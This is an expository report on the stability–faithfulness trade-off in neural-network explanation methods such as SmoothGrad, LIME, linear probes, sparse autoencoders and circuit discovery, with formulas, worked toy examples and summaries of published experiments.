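# The trade-off between stability and faithfulness in explanations of neural networks

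## Explanation tools and the meanings of stability and faithfulness

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. A person with access to the network can read every parameter and still not know why it labels one chest X-ray as pneumonia and the next as healthy. Researchers have built tools to help explain such decisions. Each tool takes a trained network and returns something a person can inspect, such as a map of the pixels that influenced a decision or a diagram of the parts of the network that produced it. Here, *explanation* means what such a tool returns.

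Explanations are often unsteady. A little noise in the image or a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) can produce a different map. The usual remedy is a *stabilizing step*, which is any operation intended to make explanations more reproducible, such as averaging over several runs or penalizing large weights. Researchers disagree about whether the steadier output still describes the network, partly because "stable" and "faithful" each have several meanings in this literature, and a result about one meaning does not necessarily apply to another.

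### What the tools output

The *gradient* of a classifier is a list of numbers, one per pixel, each giving how fast the predicted class's score changes as that pixel gets brighter. If a network labels a photograph "match stick" and brightening one pixel raises the match-stick score by 0.02 per unit of brightness, the gradient's entry for that pixel is 0.02.

A *saliency map* scores each input feature (in an image, each pixel) by how much it matters to the output. On the match-stick photograph, it might highlight the flame. The sizes of the gradient's entries can serve as the scores, and several methods modify them. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients averages it along a straight path from a blank image to the real one. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) doesn't use gradients. It generates random variations of the input,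 records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. It then treats input features with large coefficients as important.

The remaining tools examine the network's internal activations, the long vector of numbers it computes from its input at each layer. A *linear probe* is a small linear model fitted to predict a property from those activations. The fitted probe gives a direction in activation space along which the property appears to vary. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) fitted a probe to the language model Llama-2-7B to predict people's years of birth from the 4,096 activations at the last token of each person's name.

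A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$a \approx a_0 + \sum_i c_i(a)\, d_i$$

Each dictionary entry is a *feature* with a direction $d_i$ and an activation $c_i$. For any one input, nearly all the $c_i$ are zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained an SAE on a small language model. One of the SAE's features was active on percent signs, and another on adverbs of frequency such as "often".

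A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) uses three tasks, including "greater-than", in which the prompt contains a year and the model has to continue with a later one. To find a task's circuit, researchers replace a component's value with the value it takes on an altered prompt, measure how much the output changes, average over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects.

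### Stable against what?

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed existing definitions and found that different papers call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. In this reference, stability means how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter varies, and each use of the term needs to specify what varies. Four cases come up often. The findings that first raised concern about them date mostly from 2017 to 2020 and involve image classifiers and small tabular models. These findings are now historical, but the distinctions between the cases have lasted.

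Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a small network classified correctly and looked for imperceptible changes that would alter the saliency map without changing the predicted label. When random noise shifted every pixel up or down by 8 intensity levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average. Noise designed to alter the map had a larger effect. In a picture of a trailer truck, it moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck.

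A gradient measures the slope of the network's function at one point. Where the function bends sharply, two nearby points have different slopes, so their gradient maps differ even though both are correct. The fragility then comes from the network, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the maps were wrong. A purely linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it does not have this problem.

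Retraining a network with the same architecture from different random parameters can give similar accuracy but different saliency maps. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods this way on chest X-rays, comparing maps with a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. For collapsed lungs, the most repeatable method scored 0.643 and the least repeatable, SmoothGrad, scored 0.176. Networks trained directly to outline the abnormality scored 0.976.

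SmoothGrad came last on the pneumonia images too, below the plain gradient it is meant to stabilize. But Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found that smoothing made maps more stable to retraining on standard image datasets. A smoother-looking map is therefore not always more repeatable. How much agreement to expect between maps is also debatable, since two separately trained networks are different functions. Arun and colleagues call agreement an ideal trait, not a requirement.

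Rerunning an explanation tool with another seed keeps the model and the input fixed and changes only the tool's own random choices. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on single data points and found that it selected different input features from run to run. They had generated the data themselves, so they knew which features mattered at each point. In some regions, LIME mostly picked features that mattered across the whole dataset and missed the locally relevant ones. Drawing LIME's random variations of the input from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide recovered much of the local signal. More repetitions at the original width would have made the selections in those regions more stable, but still wrong.

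Rerunning an SAE means training it again on the same model. When Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 131,000 dictionary entries on Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, just 30% of the features matched. The results of circuit finding also vary with the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues measure this variation by redrawing the prompt set 100 times and repeating the whole procedure each time.

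*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) varied the settings that users of saliency methods tend to pick by habit. One method slides a grey patch over the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. In a picture where a tennis ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all produced blank maps because they covered too little of the ball to change the score much. In a picture where the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches highlighted a region bigger than the ball.

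An explanation tool's settings can affect its results far more than its random seed does. Bansal and colleagues scored LIME's maps by measuring how fast the class probability rose as they pasted the highest-rated pixels into an empty image. Changing the number of image segments LIME uses varied the average score about 130 times as much as changing its seed. Good agreement across ten seeds therefore doesn't show that LIME's explanations are stable under different settings.

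### Faithful to what?

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers use narrower measures, which differ from tool to tool.

Ye and Farnia measure fidelity by *closeness to the raw gradient*. Their fidelity error is the expected distance between a smoothed map and the unsmoothed one, in the worst case over inputs and training sets. The plain gradient therefore has zero error by definition, and altering it can only increase the error. This is a sensible standard for someone who wants the exact local slope, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that the local slope is a poor guide to what happens when a whole region of the image changes.

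*Infidelity* is a measure for that second person. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x) - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input, and $\Phi(f,x)$ is the explanation, a vector with one score per input feature. $I$ is a random perturbation subtracted from the input, for example one that blanks out a square of pixels. The first term is the drop in output that the explanation predicts for this perturbation, and the second is the actual drop. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between them, so lower values are better.

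An explanation's infidelity depends heavily on the perturbation used to measure it. For example, the single-input model $f(x) = x^2$ has a gradient of 6 at $x = 3$. Subtracting 1 from the input lowers the output from 9 to 4, a drop of 5. The gradient predicts a drop of 6, so its infidelity is 1, while an explanation with the score 5 has infidelity 0. If the perturbation is only 0.1, the output drops by 0.59 and the gradient predicts 0.6. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that as perturbations to single input features shrink towards zero, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient. For other perturbations, other well-known methods are optimal. A smoothed map can therefore be further from the raw gradient and still have lower infidelity.

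Probes need a different test, because a property can be readable from the activations without the model making any use of it. *Intervention faithfulness* is the degree to which changing an activation along the explained direction changes the output as the explanation predicts. Emneby and colleagues take one person born in the 1920s and another born in the 1980s, and overwrite the first person's activation along the probe's direction with the second person's value. The model then completes a sentence giving the first person's year of birth. If the direction is the one the model uses, the predicted decade should move towards the eighties. Their intervention loss is

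$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\tilde{y} - g(z + \delta z)\|^2\,\right]$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the output after the change, $z$ the original value of the property, $\delta z$ the intended shift and $g$ the correct output for each value. The test requires knowing $g$, which is easy for birth decades and much harder for a property like honesty.

For SAEs the most direct measure is *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reproduce. It requires only the activations. But the output may depend heavily on a direction in which the activations hardly vary, and an SAE can drop that direction at little cost in reconstruction error. Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction in place of the original activation, run the rest of the model, and see how much worse it predicts text. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving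 Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, report this as the *loss recovered*:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}$$

$L$ is the model's average prediction loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place, with the original activation, or with all zeros. If those losses were 3.5, 3.0 and 8.0, the loss recovered would be 90%. Zeroing out a layer's activations can be very destructive, so the percentage may be high even when the model has lost a sizeable amount of ability. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also describes comparing the model's full distribution of predictions before and after the swap. Méloux and colleagues make a similar comparison for circuits by running the circuit without the rest of the model and counting the inputs on which its answer differs from the full model's.

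### Why stability alone is worthless

Yeh and colleagues pair infidelity with a measure of stability to small input changes, *max-sensitivity*:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|$$

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation as the input moves anywhere within a distance $r$. In the toy case, the explanation is the gradient $2x$, which equals 6 at $x = 3$. Within 0.5 of that point it ranges from 5 to 7, so its max-sensitivity is 1.

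An explanation that returns the score 5 for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value. At $x = 3$, with a perturbation of 1, it happens to be exactly right, but at $x = 10$ the same perturbation lowers the output by 19, and the squared gap is 196. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation always minimizes max-sensitivity, though it carries no information about the model. It would also pass the other stability tests, since it stays the same after retraining, with any seed and at any setting.

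Arun and colleagues used a nearly constant explanation as a baseline. They averaged all the expert outlines of collapsed lungs in their training and validation images and used this single picture as the "map" for every patient, regardless of what the classifier did. It located the abnormality significantly better than four of the eight saliency methods and was statistically indistinguishable from three others. This result reveals a limitation of the test as well as of the maps, because a map can agree with a doctor's outline without being at all faithful to the network.

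### Bias and variance

Statisticians describe the effect of a stabilizing step in terms of variance and bias. If we run a tool many times and change only something that should not matter, *variance* measures how widely its answers scatter around their average, and *bias* is the distance from that average to the right answer. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so a tool can be wrong because its answers vary, because they are off on average, or both.

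A stabilizing step lowers the variance of a tool's estimates but may add bias. Suppose the correct value of a weight is 10, and a tool's estimates have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. Their expected squared error is 16. Multiplying every estimate by 0.9 cuts the variance to 12.96 and introduces a bias of 1, so the expected squared error falls to 13.96. Multiplying by 0.5 instead makes the estimates much more reproducible, with a variance of 4, but the bias grows to 5 and the expected squared error rises to 29.

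The same two effects occur in real tools. When Emneby and colleagues fit a probe without a penalty, the weight on each independent direction of variation equals that direction's covariance with the target divided by the direction's variance. Where the variance is tiny, a chance covariance in the sample produces an enormous weight. Their penalty adds a constant to the divisor, which greatly reduces these weights but also slightly shrinks the legitimate ones. In SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the usual sparsity penalty makes feature activations systematically too small. Averaging over more training runs would not remove that error, because every run shares it.

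Reproducibility figures measure only how much an explanation varies between runs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component in the circuit only when its estimated probability of belonging clears a threshold, and abstains on borderline cases. Across 40 seeds, the circuits from any two runs overlapped by 97% on average. This agreement follows from the design, and how well the circuit matches the model has to be measured separately.

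Applying this arithmetic to explanations takes some care, because bias is a distance from a right answer and the measures of faithfulness above define the right answer differently. Some of the variation may also not be noise. If two retrained networks rely on different pixels, two different maps can both be accurate, and their average may describe neither network. So for each tool, one has to settle what the explanation should match and whether the variation comes from the model or from the procedure. Only then can one ask when the bias that a stabilizing step adds outweighs the noise it removes, which is the main question in the rest of this report.

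## The view that smoothing explains a different function

With enough noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the trained model rather than of the model itself. Several papers use this fact to argue against smoothing in general. The blurred function changes gently from one input to the next, so its gradient map is steady, but the map leaves out whatever the blur removed, even if the model depends on it.

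Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed the method because raw gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the whole picture. Their map is

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + z_i), \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $f$ is the class score, $x$ the image, $n$ the number of noisy copies and each $z_i$ a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. To justify the averaging, they picked one pixel in one photograph and tracked its partial derivatives while shifting the whole photograph a very short way in a random direction. A person can't tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives changed a great deal. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that such fluctuations may be "essentially meaningless", in which case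 a local average is a better guide than the value at any one point.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" also raises the possibility that the scattered pixels might be central to how the network decides, in which case the noisy map would be the faithful one. The paper's experiments could not settle this because there was no ground truth to compare the maps against. The evaluation relied on looking at whether the highlights fell on the object or on the background. Adding noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and averaging over about 50 copies generally gave good results. But this test favours maps that match a person's expectations. If a network recognizes gazelles partly by the grass behind them, a faithful map has to highlight the grass, which would make it look worse.

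### The surrogate behind the map

As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad's average approaches the expected gradient under the noise. Differentiation is linear, so the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\nabla f(x+z)] = \nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_z[f(x+z)] = \nabla f_\sigma(x)$$

The function $f_\sigma$ is the *surrogate*, the smoother function that the map describes in place of the model. Its value at each input is a Gaussian-weighted average of the model's outputs at surrounding inputs, an operation called *convolution* with a Gaussian. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proves the identity and describes SmoothGrad as the saliency map of "a different model".

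The identity also holds for networks built from ReLUs, the most common activation function in image classifiers. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs is therefore made of linear pieces, and its gradient jumps where the input crosses from one piece to another. The surrogate has no such boundaries, so its gradient varies smoothly.

Unlike a photo editor's blur, this one mixes the model's outputs on whole images that differ from the original in every pixel and can be far from it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range typically moves the image as far, in Euclidean distance, as switching about 3,400 of those values from their minimum to their maximum. With so many dimensions, nearly all the noisy copies lie close to that distance, so SmoothGrad at this setting averages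 slopes from a distant shell around the image and almost none from its immediate surroundings.

A function of one variable makes the effect easy to calculate. Let $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(20x)$, a steady climb with a small ripple. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.1, but it is steep. The gradient is $1 + 2\cos(20x)$, which swings between −1 and 3. Averaging over Gaussian noise of width $s$ multiplies the ripple by $\exp(-200s^2)$, so the surrogate is

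$$f_s(x) = x + 0.1\,e^{-200s^2}\sin(20x)$$

| Noise width $s$ | Range of the smoothed gradient | Largest gap from the raw gradient | Fastest change in the gradient per unit of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 3 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.05 | −0.21 to 2.21 | 0.79 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 to 1.27 | 1.73 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.999 to 1.001 | 2.00 | 0.01 |

Here the trade-off is exact. The factor that makes the explanation steadier also pulls it away from the model's own slope.

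At $x = 0.157$ the true slope is −1, so raising $x$ by 0.01 lowers the output by about 0.01. The smoothed gradient with $s = 0.2$ is 1 there, as it is everywhere, so it predicts a rise of 0.01. The line $g(x) = x$ also has a gradient of 1 everywhere. With $s = 0.2$ the two functions therefore have the same explanation to within 0.001, although one of them slopes downwards over a third of its range.

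Drawing more noisy copies doesn't bring SmoothGrad's average closer to the true slope, which is 3 at $x = 0$. With $s = 0.2$, the estimate converges to 1, and increasing the number of copies from 50 to 5,000 only reduces its standard error from about 0.2 to 0.02. *AdaptGrad* (2024) makes the general point that $\sigma$ determines the value to which the average converges. Extra copies reduce the variance from SmoothGrad's random draws, while $\sigma$ sets the bias relative to the raw gradient.

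### Which details the noise removes

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses the same process in terms of frequency. Under mild conditions, a function can be written as a sum of waves. A high-frequency wave rises and falls many times as a pixel's value changes a little. Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency, which is why a ripple of height 0.1 and frequency 20 became a swing of 2 in the gradient. The gradient therefore acts as a *high-pass filter*, which exaggerates high-frequency waves, while adding noise and averaging acts as a *low-pass filter*, which suppresses them.

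SmoothGrad multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency $k$ by $k\,e^{-k^2s^2/2}$, where the factor $k$ comes from taking the gradient, the exponential comes from smoothing, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This multiplier is largest at $k = 1/s$ and falls on both sides, so a SmoothGrad map emphasizes a band of frequencies that the user sets by choosing $s$. The band peaks at a frequency of 10 when $s = 0.1$ and at 5 when $s = 0.2$.

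Moving the band can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose a model's output is $x_1 + 0.1\sin(20x_1) + 2x_2$. At $x_1 = 0$, the raw gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 2 for the second, so the first matters more. Smoothing with $s = 0.1$ changes the scores to 1.27 and 2, so the second matters more. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that such reversals can occur for SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that averages the squared gradient. In the example, its scores change from 9 and 4 to about 3.5 and 4. Each ranking is correct for some function, but only the unsmoothed ranking is based on the model's own local slopes.

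One proposal is to calculate the noise level, using the value at which the filter's spectrum most resembles the network's. This would stop two users from getting contradictory maps because they chose different settings, but the maps would still show a filtered view of the model.

An older paper disputes whether SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) argues that the method approximately adds a series of further terms to the gradient. In one dimension the series begins

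$$f'(x) + \frac{s^2}{2} f'''(x) + \frac{s^4}{8} f^{(5)}(x) + \dots$$

For the sine function, the series agrees with the convolution, since its terms add up to the same factor of $\exp(-200s^2)$. A ReLU network is linear on each piece, so its higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the series wrongly implies that noise has no effect. The convolution formula still works for such a network. In both cases, the smoothed gradient differs from the model's gradient by an amount that depends on the noise.

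### What the theorems establish

The gain in stability is the easier half of the trade-off to prove. Wang and colleagues show that if a model's output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, SmoothGrad's map changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance the input moves. For a model that outputs a probability, $F$ is 1, so the limit is 200 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 50 at $\sigma = 0.2$. They also attacked the maps directly, partly with a method from Ghorbani and colleagues, and SmoothGrad was more robust than the raw gradient or integrated gradients on most measures.

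The ceiling falls to zero as the noise grows without limit, so increasing the smoothing pushes the explanation toward a constant. Subhash and colleagues also warn of this trivial outcome.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, say they were the first to present this cost as a robustness-faithfulness trade-off. By robustness they mean resistance to adversarial changes, which are designed to alter the explanation. They prove that composing a non-robust model with a kernel, a weighting function such as SmoothGrad's Gaussian, gives strictly more robust explanations. They also argue that, for any model, an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and they prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. Tests on six explanation methods and four backbones, the network architectures on which a classifier is built, supported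 the theory.

The word "may" matters because, even if the trade-off is proven to exist, some increases in smoothing could leave faithfulness unchanged or even improve it. Subhash and colleagues are similarly cautious, writing that there "sometimes can be" a trade-off and that stability and faithfulness need not always move in opposite directions.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, another version of their paper on Gaussian smoothing, vary the training data and leave the input alone. They imagine two training sets that differ in a single example and ask how much that difference can affect the map. For the raw gradient, their upper bound on this *stability error* shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of training examples and grows with the number of training steps. For SmoothGrad, they multiply the same bound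 by

$$\left(\frac{C}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta c + 1)}$$

where $C$ depends on the network's weights, $\beta$ measures how sharply the training loss curves and $c$ sets the learning rate. The bound therefore falls towards zero as $\sigma$ grows, though more slowly than $1/\sigma$. If $\beta c$ equals 1, for example, halving the bound takes four times as much noise.

Fidelity moves the other way. Ye and Farnia prove that SmoothGrad's fidelity error is at most

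$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where $\Lambda$ again depends on the weights and $m$ is the number of input features. Doubling the noise doubles this bound. The factor $\sqrt{m}$ reflects how far the noise carries an image with many pixels, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388.

Both results are upper bounds on the error, and a rising upper bound does not prove that the error itself rises. Such a bound can be loose, as it is for the sine function. The function's slope changes by at most 40 per unit of $x$, so the gap between the smoothed and raw gradients is at most $40s$, which is 4 at $s = 0.1$ and 8 at $s = 0.2$. The largest actual gaps are 1.73 and 2.00, and the gap cannot exceed 2 at any noise level.

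The stability bound supports heavy smoothing but is uninformative about light smoothing. Its extra factor is below 1 only when $\sigma$ is larger than $C$. For very light smoothing, the bound for SmoothGrad is therefore worse than the bound for the raw gradient, even though the two maps are almost identical. For ordinary training, the analysis also assumes an activation function without kinks, which rules out ReLU. The argument for real image classifiers therefore depends on experiments.

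### Two networks trained on different halves of ImageNet

Ye and Farnia could not feasibly retrain a large network for every possible change to one training example. They instead took two disjoint sets of 500,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers, on each. They then compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. The smoothed maps used 100 noisy copies of each image, with noise of 15% of the pixel range.

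Smoothing increased the agreement between the two networks' maps on two measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps as pictures and equals 1 when they are identical, rose from 0.163 to 0.227. The other measure takes the 500 highest-scoring pixels of each map and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. It doubled from 0.061 to 0.122, which means the maps went from sharing about 57 of their top 500 pixels to sharing about 109. Nearly four fifths of the top pixels still differed between the networks.

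Integrated gradients improved by similar amounts, from 0.270 to 0.326 in SSIM and from 0.085 to 0.163 in overlap. Results for Grad-CAM were mixed. This method weights the coarse activation maps of a late layer by the gradient of the class score and enlarges the result to fit the picture. Its maps were already very similar before smoothing, with an SSIM of 0.872, which smoothing reduced to 0.846. Ye and Farnia explain that the noise sometimes changed one network's map markedly but not the other's. Yet the overlap of Grad-CAM's top pixels rose from 0.110 to 0.158. Two blurry maps can look alike and still have different top pixels, so the choice of similarity measure affects how stable a method appears.

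Smoothing also helped when the two networks were trained with different recipes, and usually when they had different architectures. The exception was Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, two more recent designs. Smoothing left the SSIM between their raw gradients unchanged at 0.201 and lowered the SSIM between their integrated gradients from 0.268 to 0.242, although the top-pixel overlap rose for both.

The distance between smoothed and unsmoothed maps grew steadily with the noise, both on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. Ye and Farnia also trained ten networks on ten separate portions of the training data. As the noise increased, the maps varied less between networks and moved further from their unsmoothed versions. Ye and Farnia describe this as more bias in exchange for less variance.

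The word "bias" depends on the openly stated choice to treat the unsmoothed map as the ground truth, which means that smoothing loses fidelity by definition. The experiments measure how far SmoothGrad moves the map, but they don't test whether the new map is a worse account of the model in any other sense.

### Measuring the loss of fine detail

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, a follow-up to the frequency analysis, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) try to put smoothness and faithfulness on a common scale. They start from a question that Smilkov and colleagues left open, whether the graininess of a raw gradient map is noise or a property of the network, and argue that it is a property of the network. ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so one would expect their gradients to be grainy. A method that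 removes the grain would then hide a real property of the network.

Their theorem links two kinds of frequency: how quickly the network's output changes as pixel values change, as in the sine example, and how quickly the saliency map changes across the picture. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that for data like photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, more high-frequency content in the network's function goes with more of it in the map. The proof considers one training example and one explained example. It uses results from kernel methods, a simpler class of models that approximates neural networks under certain conditions, and the researchers advise caution where that approximation becomes unreliable.

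To summarize a map's graininess in one number, they define its *expected frequency*:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Here $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$. If a map has 90% of its power at 2 cycles per image and 10% at 50 cycles, its expected frequency is 1.8 + 5 = 6.8. Removing the fine detail at 50 cycles lowers the expected frequency to 2.

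For faithfulness, they define the *explanation gap* as the squared distance between the gradients of the model $f$ and the surrogate $h$, summed over the data:

$$\mathrm{gap}(h) = \int \left|\nabla h(x) - \nabla f(x)\right|^2 dx$$

For the raw gradient, the surrogate is the model itself, so the gap is zero. For many other methods, nobody can write the surrogate down. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore use the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the raw gradient and the method's map, averaged over 1,000 images, as a proxy for the gap. The table gives each method's expected frequency, with its gap in brackets. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

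| Network and data | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network, Imagenette | 0.390 (0) | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.396 (0.007) |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.263 (0) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.253 (0.010) |
| ViT-B16, ImageNet | 0.222 (0) | 0.221 (0.001) | 0.181 (0.041) | 0.221 (0.001) |

On the plain ReLU network, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM each lowered the expected frequency by about a quarter. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM halved it and SmoothGrad lowered it by only 6%. On the vision transformer, SmoothGrad made almost no difference. How much fine detail a method removes therefore depends heavily on the network.

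The figures are less informative about faithfulness. When a method lowers the expected frequency, its gap equals the reduction, so the two numbers add up to the figure for the raw gradient. For the plain ReLU network, 0.286 + 0.104 and 0.293 + 0.097 both equal 0.390. The trade-off between the two columns is therefore a matter of arithmetic, since any method that makes this network's maps smoother increases the gap by the same amount, whatever the network computes.

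The stand-in can also miss large differences. Integrated gradients is calculated quite differently from the slope at the image itself, yet its gap is close to zero because the two methods produce about equally grainy maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure ignores shifts in position, but this means that a map shifted to the wrong side of the picture would have a gap of zero. The gap is best read as a measure of how much a method alters the map's texture. They describe it informally as the degree of engineering that goes into making a simpler explanation, and they recommend it only for comparing methods.

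Expected frequency doesn't measure stability, either. It describes a single map, and a smooth map could still change completely after retraining. The ResNet50 results for Grad-CAM are consistent with this. Grad-CAM produced by far the smoothest maps in the table, but in Ye and Farnia's experiment its top pixels overlapped by only 0.110 between the two networks.

### Does the case depend on the raw gradient?

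Ye and Farnia, like Mehrpanah and colleagues, judge explanations against the raw gradient. That standard suits someone checking whether a tiny change to the input could change a model's output, who needs to see the steep local slopes that smoothing removes. Ye and Farnia say that fidelity matters most for debugging, when someone wants to know why a particular network misclassified a particular image. They put stability first when researchers use saliency maps to learn about the world, such as which region of a retinal photograph is related to anaemia. A pattern that disappears when the network is retrained on similar data is of little use for that purpose.

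The argument against smoothing would be stronger if smoothing lowered scores on a measure that is not defined using the raw gradient. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) provides some evidence that it does. The paper introduces MeTFA, a procedure that smooths explanations by sampling and statistical testing, and scores the results with insertion and deletion tests, which check whether the pixels that a map highlights support the model's prediction. Smoothing slightly lowered the scores of some explanation methods, but it greatly raised them on "robust" versions of the same tests, which the paper also introduces. Yeh and colleagues scored SmoothGrad by infidelity and found that a moderate amount of smoothing reduced the error.

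## The view that moderate smoothing improves faithfulness

A raw gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the input. People who consult a saliency map usually have a larger change in mind, such as covering a dog's ears or removing a shadow from an X-ray. The gradient can fluctuate many times over a change of that size, so its value at the starting point may predict the total effect poorly. An average of nearby gradients can be more accurate.

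The function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(20x)$, used earlier to show what smoothing removes, also shows that smoothing can make a gradient's predictions more accurate over a large step. From $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, the output rises by 1.09. The raw gradient at 0 predicts a rise of 3, and the smoothed gradient with $s = 0.1$ predicts 1.27. But over a step of 0.01, the raw gradient is almost exactly right, and the smoothed gradient underestimates the rise by more than half.

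| Step from $x = 0$ | Actual rise | Raw gradient predicts | Smoothed, $s = 0.1$ | Smoothed, $s = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0299 | 0.0300 | 0.0127 | 0.0100 |
| 0.05 | 0.134 | 0.150 | 0.064 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.191 | 0.300 | 0.127 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 3.00 | 1.27 | 1.00 |

The raw gradient gives the best prediction for the two shortest steps. Smoothing with $s = 0.1$ is best for a step of 0.1, and smoothing with $s = 0.2$ is best for a step of 1. The smoothed gradient with $s = 0.1$ gives a better prediction than the raw one for every step longer than about 0.087, a little over a quarter of the ripple's wavelength.

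With several input features, the raw gradient can also be wrong about which feature matters. Yeh and colleagues construct a continuous function of two features, $a$ and $b$, whose gradient alternates in narrow stripes between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the point (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that $b$ has no effect, but raising $b$ to 15.9 lifts the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very large neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

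### The explanation with the lowest infidelity

Yeh and colleagues based a general argument on infidelity, the mean squared difference between the output changes an explanation predicts and the actual changes. They first derived the explanation with the lowest infidelity for a given distribution of perturbations.

For a single perturbation $I$, one solution is the average gradient along the straight line from $x - I$ to $x$. They write it $\mathrm{IG}(f,x,I)$, because integrated gradients uses the same kind of average. Multiplying it by the perturbation gives the output change exactly:

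$$I^{\top}\,\mathrm{IG}(f,x,I) = f(x) - f(x-I)$$

This average differs from one perturbation to the next, but the explanation is a single vector that has to cover them all. The compromise with the smallest mean squared error is

$$\Phi^*(f,x) = \left(\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\right)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[I I^{\top}\,\mathrm{IG}(f,x,I)\right]$$

as long as the first matrix has an inverse. With one input feature, $\Phi^*$ is a weighted average of the path averages, with weights $I^2$, so large perturbations count for more. Take $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, and suppose the perturbation is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The average slopes along the two paths are 5 and 4, their weights are 1 and 4, and $\Phi^*$ is $(5 + 16)/5 = 4.2$. The raw gradient is 6.

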